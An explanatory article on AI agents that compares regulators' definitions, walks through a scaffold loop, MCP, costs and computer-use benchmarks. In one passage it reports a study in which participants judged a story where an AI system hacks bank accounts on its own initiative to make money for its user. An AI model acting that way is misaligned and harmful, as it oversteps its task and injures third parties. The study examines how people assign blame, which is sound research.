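In a January 2026 report, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, distinguishes "agents" from "agentic AI". An agent is any software that carries out tasks with some degree of automation, such as a system that reorders stock. Agentic AI is the industry's term for a language model, or another large general-purpose model, that a developer has connected to tools such as databases, memory or a computer's operating system. The ICO has seen companies call chatbots without external tools "AI agents", but its report excludes these chatbots.

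According to Darous, France's CIANum defines an agent as a program that can make decisions or carry out actions by relying on AI models, which don't have to be language models. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, doesn't mention language models in its definitions, but Darous notes that its examples all involve language models or similar models.

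The ICO and NVIDIA both list learning among the traits of AI agents. The AEPD prefers to refer to memory and adaptability, because readers might take "learning" to mean that the language model retrains itself as the agent works. Usually the agent stores notes about past tasks and user preferences and later adds them to the model's input, without changing the model's weights.

"Agentic AI" causes more confusion than "AI agent" because it has two meanings. One is a system made of several agents, which is how the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the term in a February 2026 report. The report's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to achieve specific goals. In the summary, agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents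 that split up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal supervision.

The EDPS draws the same distinction, as do Sapkota and colleagues in a 2025 research paper that Darous uses as a guide to the terms. The Commission notes only that people "sometimes" use "agentic AI" this way. The ICO counts a single model with tools as agentic AI and calls several agents together a "multi-agent system". The CIANum uses "agentic AI" and "AI agent" for the same thing. The French computing research institute Inria (2026) treats coordination between agents as a feature of more advanced agentic systems, which implies that simpler ones may not need it.

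The OECD's definition combines features that don't always occur together. Three agents might divide up a ten-minute task under close supervision, and a single agent might work through the night on its own. Benthall and Clark compare splitting a job among several "agents" to breaking a large program into subroutines. This may improve performance or make the software easier to maintain, but it doesn't by itself change the system's goals or who is responsible for it. They call this use of "agency" "prosaic and watered down".

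The term "multi-agent system" has also changed in meaning. Before language models, it suggested independent parts with no one in charge, such as the cars in a traffic simulation that Darous describes. According to the AEPD, today's systems always have a layer of software that assigns roles to the agents and resolves conflicts between them.

*Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven regulatory and industry frameworks, including those of the OECD, the ICO and the US standards institute NIST, finds technical errors in every definition. It argues, for example, that they confuse what a model can do with how developers have built the system around it, and that they describe token prediction as deliberation. The ICO's wording is more accurate than this criticism suggests, because it says that how agentic a model is depends on the tools connected to it, and it refers to "reasoning-like actions" instead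 of reasoning. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework sorts AI systems by their overall level of risk, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think it should take more account of what is new about agents.

### Has the word become useless?

Bent thinks that inconsistent definitions of "agent" cause practical problems. Two papers at the same AI conference had "agents" in their titles, but one linked several language models together to make medical decisions, while the other trained agents by reinforcement learning to play games such as hide and seek. Test suites for "AI agents" measure whatever their creators assume an agent is, so their results may not be comparable. Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term", and Bent argues that language models have made the problem much worse.

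Bent proposes a minimum standard for AI agents. A system must change its environment in a meaningful and lasting way, pursue goals through multi-step planning and adjust them to circumstances, and keep a record of the state of its environment that persists between interactions. A system that meets all three requirements is then rated as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and autonomy.

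Bent does not count simple chatbots as agents because they only map inputs to outputs. A language model with tools is a borderline case that depends on how its developers built it. A standard robot vacuum cleaner does count as an agent, and Bent rates its autonomy as intermediate because it can clean on its own and return to its charger when the battery runs low.

The three tests are clearer than most, but Bent doesn't apply them consistently. Expert systems, which give advice from stored rules, fail partly because they can't learn. But learning isn't one of the tests, and Bent says the vacuum cleaner can't improve with experience either.

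Others see no need for a minimum. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom Bent quotes, sees a "gray zone" between a model prompted once, which clearly isn't an agent, and a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps, which clearly is. According to Bent, Ng favours a broad definition on the grounds that a strict one could discourage new ideas and exclude useful research. The AEPD similarly calls the technology a "grayscale". Treating agency as a matter of degree also lets people record that a chatbot with search chooses its own searches and can't make purchases, even if they disagree about whether it is an agent.

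It is hard to list AI agents without a threshold, because each system must be either included or left out. Casper and colleagues faced this problem when they compiled the AI Agent Index, a public database of agents in use, whose first edition covers systems available by the end of 2024. They declined to define "agent" and relied on Chan and colleagues' four properties, each of which comes in degrees. To be included, a system needed meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot that could hold open-ended conversations and search the web, and the ability to carry out a diverse range of tasks. They excluded bare language models, most toolkits for building agents, and research prototypes that nobody had put to practical use. They also used some discretion to include a few systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3.

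Sixty-seven systems qualified, and 50 of them specialised in software engineering or computer use. Many customer-service products advertised as "agentic" didn't qualify. The comparison with ChatGPT-4o was a sensible test in 2024, but general-purpose models now have computer use built in, so the same rule today would admit many products that people think of as chatbots.

### Five systems under six definitions

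The table below applies six of these definitions to five typical systems. The image generator turns a description into a picture. The chatbot decides when to search the web, but can't change anything there. The email workflow is the shop's original program, which follows fixed steps. The coding agent edits files, runs tests and tries again if they fail, and the desktop agent uses ordinary programs by clicking and typing. The verdicts follow from the wording of the definitions; the organisations haven't ruled on these cases.

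| System | Anthropic: agent | European Commission: AI agent | ICO: agentic AI | Bent: agent | Casper and colleagues: in the index | OECD: agentic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Chatbot with search | Yes | Yes | Probably | No: it changes nothing lasting | No: no more agency than ChatGPT-4o | No |
| Fixed email workflow | No: the code sets the steps | Probably | Doubtful: it has tools, but is too limited | No: it doesn't plan | No: it does only one job | No |
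| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it keeps a record between sessions | Yes, unless it only proposes fixes on request | Only if several agents work together |
| Desktop agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it keeps a record between sessions | Yes | Only if several agents work together |

The image generator and the last two systems cause little disagreement, except over the OECD's separate use of "agentic AI". The chatbot and the email workflow are hard to classify because people expect an agent both to choose its own steps and to have real effects, and the chatbot does only the first while the workflow does only the second.

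Which half of the definition matters more depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a system can handle an unfamiliar computer task needs to know whether it chooses its own steps, because fixed steps only work for the task the programmer had in mind. Someone worried about harm has reason to include the email workflow, because it could send a wrong answer to thousands of customers even though it doesn't choose its steps.

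The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission holds that the Act's definitions of an "AI system" and a general-purpose model cover them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported a warning from the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky that the Act's definition may not capture what agents do on their own. The Act defines an AI system by outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions" and doesn't mention actions. However, "such as" allows for other outputs, and an agent's choice to send an email closely resembles a decision.

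Under the Act, how autonomously a system acts can matter more than whether it is called an agent. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it counts as posing a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. Agents that deal with people or generate content have also had to meet transparency rules since 2 August 2026. Further requirements depend on whether the system is high-risk.

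The AEPD advises organisations to ignore the name. Its example is an agent that finds a trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels, checks the exchange rate and the weather, and buys the tickets. This resembles the assistant that Wooldridge and Jennings imagined in 1995. The AEPD points out that an office assistant or an outside travel agency could do the same job with the same data, so the basic data protection questions are the same for all three. An organisation should answer those questions first and then consider what the agent adds, such as the number of outside services that might receive the employee's details.

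The amount of choice a system has also affects whom people hold responsible for harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants to read a story in which an AI system makes money for its user by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses. Three separate groups of just over 50 people each read a different version of the story.

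| Who chose what | AI's causal rating | User's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| The AI chose both | 78.1 | 48.0 |

The ratings reversed when the AI chose the means, which is roughly where Anthropic draws the line between workflows and agents. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. Blame followed the same pattern. Participants blamed the user much more than the AI in the first version (86.7 against 47.4), but blamed the AI more in the second (73.7 against 49.7).

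Autonomy may not explain the whole reversal. The user asks for a crime in the first version but only for money in the second, so the innocent request could explain part of the drop in blame. Participants also judged a short fictional story rather than a court case. In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, the story split the AI into a language model and an agentic tool, and participants rated the tool as the greater cause of the harm.

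## How does the software around a model turn it into an agent?

The scaffold that turns a language model into an agent can be very short. Its core is a loop, which looks roughly like this in pseudocode:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + request
repeat at most 50 times:
    output = model(context)
    add output to context
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output
    call = parse(output)
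    if allowed(call):
        result = execute(call)
    else:
        result = "Permission denied"
    add result to context
return "Stopped: turn limit reached"
```

The context is everything the model receives as input, and one pass through the loop is a turn. The model runs only in the third line. Ordinary code handles the rest, including the permission check, which can consult a fixed list of safe operations or pause to ask the user. The loop ends when the model outputs text without a tool call, which the scaffold treats as the final answer. The limit is needed because a model that gets stuck may keep calling tools indefinitely.

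### A wrong total, turn by turn

Suppose an expense sheet has five amounts in cells B2 to B6 and their total in B7. The total looks too low, so the owner asks an agent to find the mistake and fix it. (The sheet and the tools are invented, but the calls have the usual form.) On the first turn, the model outputs:

```
{"name": "read_cells",
 "arguments": {"file": "expenses.xlsx", "range": "B2:B7"}}
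```

The scaffold reads the file and adds the result to the context:

```
{"B2": "120", "B3": "80", "B4": "200", "B5": "150", "B6": "50",
 "B7": {"formula": "=SUM(B2:B5)", "value": "400"}}
```

The formula stops a row early and leaves out the 50 in B6. On the second turn, the model outputs a `write_cell` call that changes the formula to `=SUM(B2:B6)`. The call would alter the file, so the scaffold prompts the owner for approval before running it. The result shows a new total of 450.

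But the five amounts add up to 600. An agent that stopped here would have reported a repair and left the total wrong. On the third turn, the model calls a tool that lists the type of each cell and finds that B5 contains the text "150" rather than the number. Spreadsheet programs skip text when they add up a range. On the fourth turn, the model replaces the text with a number, which brings the total to 600. On the fifth, it outputs a short explanation with no tool call.

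The model's weights contain nothing about this spreadsheet. The model detected the second fault only because the amounts from the first turn were still in its context when the 450 arrived.

### Where the reasoning between actions came from

Before the third call, the model had to work out that 450 was still wrong. Agents commonly write out such reasoning before they act, a practice that goes back to a method called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as enlarging the set of actions an agent can choose from. If A is the set of actions that the environment accepts and L is the set of all possible texts, a ReAct agent chooses from A ∪ L. A text from L, called a "thought", changes nothing in the environment and returns no observation, but it stays in the context and can guide later steps.

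Yao and colleagues tested this on Google's PaLM-540B without changing its weights. They put up to six human-written worked examples in the prompt and gave the model three operations: search for a Wikipedia page, find a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. The model had to answer questions that draw on several articles in one test, HotpotQA, and verify claims in the other, Fever.

| Method | HotpotQA, % correct | Fever, % correct |
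|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct combined with a vote among reasoning-only answers | 35.1 | 64.6 |

ReAct scored higher than actions alone on both tests but slightly lower than reasoning alone on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues read 200 of the HotpotQA attempts to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none with ReAct. However, ReAct led to more logical errors, and the model often got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

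ReAct's more striking results came from a text-based household game called ALFWorld and a simulated web shop, where it beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 and 10 percentage points, respectively. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for such results. It attributes the success in ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples resembled the test tasks, and finds that even swapping in synonyms could worsen the method's performance. If this explanation is right, the model was partly copying a pattern in its prompt.

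That is a serious objection to teaching a model through examples in the prompt, but a weaker one to the loop itself. Yao and colleagues also tested four methods on two smaller versions of PaLM. ReAct did worst when the models were only prompted, but best after they were trained on 3,000 successful trajectories.

Developers have since moved much of this behaviour into training. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu et al., 2026) reproduces part of the prompt of OpenClaw, a scaffold that many people run around the clock on a Mac Mini. The full prompt has over 33,000 characters, and the part printed in the paper is mostly lists of tools and rules. It doesn't include instructions to alternate thoughts and actions, because current models already do so. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lets developers choose among five levels of reasoning effort instead of writing examples of reasoning. OpenAI also says it trained the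 model to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries.

### Connecting the tools

A model learns what a tool does from the tool's definition. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard, a definition consists mainly of a name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs the tool expects. For `read_cells`, the inputs would be a file and a range. Definitions take up room in the context even if the agent never uses the tools. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the company's standard tools for operating a desktop add about 4,500 tokens to a request, and those for a browser add about 6,600.

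MCP mainly saves developers duplicate work. Without a shared protocol, linking 10 AI applications to 20 services could require up to 200 connections. With one, developers write one connection for each application and one for each service, or 30 in total. Anthropic developed MCP, which Darous calls the dominant standard for most uses of agents.

An application that uses MCP requests a list of the service's tools and adds their descriptions to the context. When the model outputs a call, the application forwards it to the service in a `tools/call` message, then adds the reply to the context. The project behind the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported in July that developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month. It also released a version in which each request contains everything the service needs to handle it, so the service no longer has to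 keep a session open. If a job spans several calls, such as filling a shopping basket, the service can issue a reference number, which the model includes in its later calls. The developers found that this worked better than hidden session data, because the number is in the model's context and the model can pass it from one tool to another.

### Keeping a long job on track

Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. GPT-6 Astra's is 1,050,000 tokens, which a day of screenshots and log files can fill. The scaffold can then have the model summarise the older turns and continue from the summary. The model loses anything the summary leaves out, unless a copy exists elsewhere.

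Notes are one way to keep a copy. OpenClaw stores them in ordinary text files, and its prompt includes an instruction to search them before answering questions about past work, dates or the user's preferences. The model then fetches only the lines needed, which keeps the context small.

Skills are written instructions for a particular kind of job. OpenClaw comes with 53 of them, but its prompt contains only a short description of each, and the model opens the full instructions when one fits the task. For example, the skill for Apple's Reminders app explains how to use `remindctl`, a program that lets an agent create a reminder by typing a command instead of finding and clicking buttons. Without the skill, a model that didn't know about `remindctl` would have to discover it or work without it.

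A subagent is another run of the loop with its own context. The agent with the expense sheet might have one read 40 scanned receipts and report only the amounts. This keeps the receipts out of the main context, but the main agent has to rely on the report. AgentS3, a scaffold that divides the work among several roles, limits its coding agent's report to 150 words but requires the report to include instructions for checking any files the agent changed. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic advertises a model that can coordinate more than a thousand subagents.

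AgentS3 also has a separate reviewer, a model with a different prompt. It reads the trajectory so far and reports whether the work is off course, on course or finished. Its instructions are not to suggest a next action and to watch especially for repeated actions. Agents still get stuck in loops of repeated actions, as they did in the early ReAct experiments. In a run with a plain scaffold and no reviewer, Fu and colleagues saw a smaller model, Qwen3VL-32B, issue the same search command 40 times in a row because it couldn't tell from the screenshots that the terminal window wasn't active.

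Approval requests are for actions where a mistake would be serious. In November 2024, Model Context Protocol (2024) recommended that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call. A service can also ask for confirmation during a call. This required a connection that stayed open until the July 2026 version of the protocol. Now the service replies that it needs more input, and the application asks the user and resends the call with the answer. The database company Supabase wants to use this before running a query that would delete data.

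An approval rule is more reliable in the software than in the prompt. OpenClaw's prompt tells the model to pause and ask if its instructions conflict, but a model can fail to follow its prompt. In the loop at the start of this section, a call that the user has refused never reaches `execute`, whatever the model outputs.

### Why long runs cost so much

A model retains nothing from one call to the next, so it has to process the whole context again on every turn. If the context starts at C tokens and each turn adds d more, the input over n turns comes to

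nC + d × n(n − 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns, so a job with twice as many turns can cost nearly four times as much.

An agent might start with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions and add 2,000 tokens each turn, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return 1,500. After 100 turns, the model has read a total of 10.9 million tokens, although no single input exceeded 208,000. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its current top model for general use. The input therefore costs $87.20 and the output $2.

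Caching removes most of this cost. Anthropic keeps the processed form of the earlier context and charges $0.20 per million tokens to reuse it. Storing new tokens costs $10 per million, if Anthropic's usual 25% surcharge applies to this model.

| | 100 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Total input | 10.9 million tokens | 41.8 million tokens |
| Cost without caching | $89.20 | $338.40 |
| Cost with caching | $6.22 | $16.36 |

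The saving depends heavily on the provider's price for cached input. OpenAI charges $1 per million cached input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, which would bring the cached 100-turn run to about $16.

The saving also depends on how the scaffold behaves. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes. If the owner of the expense sheet takes ten minutes to approve a change near the end of the 100-turn run, the scaffold has to store the whole context again, which costs about $2 instead of 4 cents. A cache also works only while the beginning of the context stays the same, which is one reason the July version of MCP has services list their tools in a consistent order.

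Even short tasks follow this pattern. In Fu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 8.6 steps per task in OpenClaw, reading 263,000 tokens and writing 1,200. The average task cost $1.35, including about 3 cents for output. That total matches the list price without a caching discount, so a scaffold that used the cache well would have reduced the cost.

### One model, three scaffolds

Fu and colleagues built MacAgentBench to test scaffolds as well as models. They wrote or adapted 169 tasks in 25 applications on Apple's macOS and made four versions of each, with different wording, names and dates, for a total of 676. One task is to add the line "Reviewed on Tuesday." to a note, and another is to set a weekday alarm and then turn it off. Each attempt starts on a fresh virtual machine and can take up to 50 steps. A script then checks the state of the machine, for example whether the note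 contains the new line.

They ran the tasks in three scaffolds. The simplest gives the model only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. AgentS3 adds code execution and its team of roles, and OpenClaw adds ready-made skills, memory and web search. The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of the models solved in one attempt.

| Model | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | AgentS3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
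| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2 | 66.9 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.4 | 58.9 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.2 | 54.3 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 21.3 | 37.4 | 33.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 6.4 | 13.5 | 0.0 |

OpenClaw nearly doubled Claude's score. InternVL scored zero because it couldn't produce tool calls in the format that OpenClaw requires.

Fu and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's lead mainly to its skills. They compared tasks that a skill covers with tasks that none does, and on the second group OpenClaw did worse than the plain scaffold for five of eight models. GPT-5.4, for example, fell from 45.6% to 33.8%. But their explanation doesn't fit Claude very well:

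| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | AgentS3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a skill | 55.9 | 84.3 | 89.4 |
| Tasks without a skill | 16.2 | 48.8 | 45.6 |

On tasks that no skill covers, Claude solved 29.4 percentage points more in OpenClaw than with the plain scaffold, compared with 33.5 points more on tasks that a skill covers. AgentS3 has no skills, yet Claude did nearly as well with it as with OpenClaw on the tasks that skills cover, and OpenClaw's lead disappeared on the rest. Most of Claude's gain therefore probably comes not from skills but from something both scaffolds offer, such as the ability to run commands and scripts directly.

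A cleaner test of the skills would run OpenClaw on the same tasks with the skills switched on and off. The two groups of tasks differ in other ways too, since Claude did much better on the tasks with a skill even in the plain scaffold. The choice of applications also favours OpenClaw, because several of them, such as SongSee (which draws pictures of sound files) and GifGrep (which searches for animated images), are command-line programs for which OpenClaw comes with a skill of the same name.

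### What does the score belong to?

GPT-5.4 beats Claude by 19 points with a screenshot-only scaffold, but Claude beats GPT-5.4 by 13 in OpenClaw. Which of the two is better at operating a Mac therefore depends on the scaffold. A scaffold's contribution can't simply be subtracted from the scores, because it differs between models. Moving from the screenshot-only scaffold to OpenClaw raised Claude's score by 34.5 points and GPT-5.4's by 2.3, but lowered InternVL's by 6.4.

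Testing every model in the same plain scaffold introduces its own bias. The plain scaffold in MacAgentBench required Claude to write Python commands for the mouse and keyboard, but Anthropic trains Claude on the company's own tools. Claude's score of 39.2% may therefore understate how well it can work from a screen. The combined score of a model and its scaffold is the useful one for choosing a product, provided that the product uses the same scaffold as the test. Results from several scaffolds are more informative than results from one when comparing models.

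### Do better models need less scaffolding?

GPT-5.4's results suggest that they might, since its score barely changed between scaffolds. But Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, gained the most from extra scaffolding. One of the weakest models couldn't use OpenClaw at all, so a model needs some ability to benefit from scaffolding and more to do without it.

A stronger model can also build tools it lacks. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5 a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar on a web page and one sentence asking it to find the cause. The model ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, and Willison hadn't told it to use any browser automation. Using the command line, the agent wrote a script to take screenshots of browser windows, edited the site's templates to simulate a key press, and built a small web server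 to collect measurements from the page. The fix was two lines of code. At full prices, the session would have cost about $12.

This is a single session that Willison wrote up because it was surprising, but it shows which parts of a scaffold a capable model can replace. The model used the command line, a general tool, in place of several specialized ones that a developer might otherwise have built. Claude Code still had to run every command and keep the record. Partway through, one of Anthropic's safeguards switched the job to an older Claude Opus model, which had the full transcript in its context and continued with the same techniques until it had found and tested the fix.

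Permission checks are harder to move from the software into the model. Better training can make a model more likely to ask before it deletes something, but the owner of the expense sheet can refuse a change only if the software waits for an answer.

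## How does an agent read a screen and operate a mouse and keyboard?

An agent operates a screen using the same loop, but its tool calls are clicks and keystrokes, and the results are pictures of the screen. In 2017, before ChatGPT existed, researchers at Stanford and OpenAI trained programs to complete small tasks on web pages with a mouse and keyboard in a project called World of Bits. Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, and OpenAI released Operator, an agent that worked in its own web browser, in January 2025. The built-in versions followed in 2026.

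### One click, from screenshot to screenshot

Suppose an agent has to correct the total in the expense sheet through the spreadsheet program's window. One step might go like this (the numbers are invented):

1. The scaffold captures the screen, which is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, and shrinks the picture to 1,280 by 720 to save tokens.
2. The model receives the picture along with the request and the record of earlier steps. It writes a short description of its target, "cell B7, which holds the total", and then a call to click at (208, 200).
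3. The scaffold multiplies both coordinates by 1.5 to undo the shrinking and has the operating system press and release the mouse button at (312, 300).
4. The spreadsheet program reacts as it would to a physical mouse and selects whatever is at that point.
5. The scaffold waits for the window to settle and captures a new screenshot, which shows whether B7 now has a border around it.

The model generates the coordinates as tokens, like the rest of its output, so nothing guarantees that B7 is at that point. If the click lands on B8, the only sign is a misplaced border in the next screenshot.

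*UI-Mate* (2026), a report on an open model for operating desktops, timed this cycle in a real run. The median step took 3.0 seconds, including 2.1 seconds for the model call.

The actions themselves are few. A typical set for a desktop looks like this:

| Action | What the model supplies | Example in the expense sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Click, double-click or right-click | A position | Select cell B7 |
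| Type | Text | Enter `=SUM(B2:B6)` |
| Key press | A key or combination | Save with Ctrl+S |
| Scroll | A position, direction and distance | Bring lower rows into view |
| Drag | A start and an end position | Select B2 to B6 |
| Wait | A number of seconds | Let the "Save As" window open |

Many agents can do more than use a mouse and keyboard. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a model that can also run a command, call an API, ask the user a question, or end the task and report success or failure. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) reports that in runs on a test of 108 long desktop jobs, 27% of actions were clicks, 25% were terminal commands, 14% were keyboard shortcuts and 14% were waiting.

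### Pixels, page code and numbered marks

A screenshot is the most general thing to show a model, because every program with a window has one. But it leaves out whatever the program doesn't draw. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, put this mathematically. Let s be the program's state, meaning everything it has stored, and f(s) the picture it draws. If two different states give the same picture, so that

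f(s₁) = f(s₂) although s₁ ≠ s₂,

no model can tell from the picture alone which state the program is in, however well it reads images.

A cell that shows 600 may contain a formula or a number that somebody typed. If an amount behind the total changes next month, only the formula will update. An agent can often check what a cell contains by clicking on it, or see an off-screen row by scrolling, but each check takes another step.

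A second option is to give the model a text description of the screen. Operating systems maintain an accessibility tree, a structured list of the controls in a window, mainly so that screen readers can describe them to blind people. An entry might give a control's type (button), name (Save), state (enabled) and position. A web page's code can serve as a similar description. The model can then pick a control by its name or reference number instead of estimating coordinates. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), the model outputs an instruction to type "hello" into element 1, and the software locates that element.

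This makes aiming easy, but the description leaves out how the screen looks, such as which picture is crooked or whether a chart's labels overlap. Its quality also depends on the program's developers. A button they never named may appear only as "button", and a drawing program's whole canvas may be a single entry. Long web pages can produce descriptions that fill the context.

A 2023 technique called Set-of-Mark offers a compromise. Software draws a number on each object in the screenshot, and the model picks a number instead of working out where to click. The model still sees the layout and colours, but it can choose only objects the software found, so it can't select a blank spot in a drawing. The numbers can also cover small text in a crowded toolbar.

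Tests of desktop agents now usually use plain screenshots, which *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes as standard practice. The model must therefore work out from the image exactly where to click.

### How well do models aim?

Converting a target such as "cell B7" into screen coordinates such as (208, 200) is called grounding. Researchers test it separately from the rest of a task by giving a model a screenshot and an instruction, then checking whether the point it returns falls inside the correct control.

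*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is a hard version of this test, based on professional software such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB. People with at least five years' experience of a program took screenshots during their usual work, then drew a box around a control and wrote an instruction for it, such as "delete file or folder". At least two annotators reviewed each example. The test has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications and three operating systems.

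The targets cover only 0.07% of the screen on average, compared with 2.01% in an earlier test called ScreenSpot. A target with that area and the same proportions as the screen would span about 2.6% (√0.0007) of its width and height, or 51 by 29 pixels on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080. QwenVL, one of the first models tested, worked with images of 448 by 448 pixels, where the same target would be about 12 by 12.

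OS-Atlas-7B, the best model at first, hit 18.9% of the targets. Li and colleagues then had GPT-4o suggest where on the screen to look, based partly on what usually appears near the target (a "new" button tends to be close to "delete"). Their software cropped the picture to the most likely areas and ran OS-Atlas again on the crops. Its score rose to 48.1% with no further training, so many of the misses came from the size of the picture rather than from misunderstanding the instruction.

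Scores have risen quickly since then. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) reached 52.8% with a small model that narrows its focus in stages, and Alibaba's model reached 81.5% in July 2026 with the help of zooming. In September 2026, OpenAI published scores for three models without tools:

| Model | Targets hit | Misses out of 1,581 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | 365 |
| Claude Fable 5 (run with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos) | 87.3% | 201 |
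| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | 115 |

Missing one target in 14 would still be a nuisance in a job with hundreds of clicks. However, most buttons in everyday software are larger than the test's targets, and an agent that sees it has missed can try again. The test is easier than real work in one respect, because the instruction tells the model what to look for.

Failures in full tasks suggest that clicking in the right place is no longer the main problem for the best models. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, read 80 failed attempts by GPT-5.4, which saw only screenshots. In 39% of them, the agent mainly failed to find the right menu or control, or acted on the wrong one. In the other 61%, it got the procedure wrong, for example by doing things in the wrong order or skipping a confirmation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate, but misplaced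 clicks can explain only part of the first group.

Spelling out the procedure for 176 tasks, down to the menu names, made the agent about a fifth faster but barely raised its success rate, from 59.7% to 60.2%. So the agent's failures came from more than not knowing the steps, since it still had to carry them out and keep track of what had changed. *OSWORLD 2.0* similarly attributes most failures on its longer jobs to problems like forgotten constraints and skipped checks rather than basic control of the interface.

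### Moving windows, drawing and hidden data

An agent chooses where to click from a screenshot, so it can miss if the screen changes before it clicks. Six of the jobs in *OSWORLD 2.0* test this, including one on a booking page with a moving pop-up. A person can watch the pop-up while moving the mouse, but an agent aims at where it was a few seconds earlier. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed three of the six jobs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed none.

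Drawing and dragging need more exact positioning than clicking a button. An agent can click anywhere on the button, but a wall in an architect's drawing has to end where the next one begins. Alibaba's drag action takes only a start and an end point, so a curve would need many separate drags. About 42% of the tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* depend on exact placement or geometry, such as rebuilding a part in the design program FreeCAD.

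Long drawings also use up an agent's steps. Zhou and colleagues asked agents to draw a four-page diagram of a software system in the program draw.io. All the agents that worked from the screen failed, and in the attempts the paper describes, they ran out of steps with only part of the diagram done. Agents with commands for adding pages, shapes and connecting lines finished it.

Failures caused by hidden data are harder to notice, since the screen can look right when the file is wrong. In the expense sheet, the text "150" and the number 150 may differ on screen only in their alignment. Yang and colleagues describe a calendar import in which the downloaded file was complete but the calendar stored only 8 of 14 events.

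### Why is it slow, and does batching help?

Aggarwal and colleagues report that standard setups take two to three seconds from sending an action to returning a screenshot. At three seconds a step, 30 clicks take a minute and a half. Part of the delay is deliberate, and the wait also gives the program time to open a menu or load a page.

They built a faster system that returns the screenshot in 2 to 28 milliseconds. For GPT-6 Astra, this cut the time spent on the computer's side from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task, but the average task took longer, 99.0 seconds instead of 89.5, because screenshots now arrived before the screen had updated. In one run, the agent opened the "Save As" window, received a screenshot without it, and requested another 5.8 seconds later. Waiting a tenth of a second would have been enough, but current models aren't good at choosing such short waits.

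Less reasoning doesn't always save time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 492 seconds per task at its low reasoning setting and 268 at medium. At the low setting it wrote less but took 56 steps instead of 33, some of them repeated attempts to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations.

A more reliable remedy is to send several actions at once. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) gives the example of clicking on a text field, typing and pressing Enter. The model can choose all three actions from one screenshot because nothing relevant on the screen changes between them. The scaffold runs them in order and returns one new screenshot.

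Batching actions helps most with forms. *Building Browser Agents* found that batching cut the tool calls needed to fill in a 28-field web form from 38 to 10, and the time from 245 to 105 seconds. The gain is smaller on mixed tasks. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited GPT-6 Astra to one action per reply, its score stayed the same but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

When an agent sends several actions together, the later ones go ahead even if the first has an unexpected result. If a click opens a warning instead of a text field, the text typed next may be lost or go into the wrong place. Models seem to have learned some caution about this. In the runs that *CUA-Gym* (2026) analysed, the agent sent 98% of its right-clicks and 91% of its ordinary clicks alone, since clicks often open something new. It never sent a scroll alone, because a scroll is usually part of a longer gesture,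 such as moving the mouse to a list and then scrolling it.

### Should agents use graphical interfaces at all?

A short script could correct the expense sheet without clicking anything. Some researchers therefore think an agent should avoid the screen when it can, since the screen was designed for human eyes and hands and is a less direct way to do the work.

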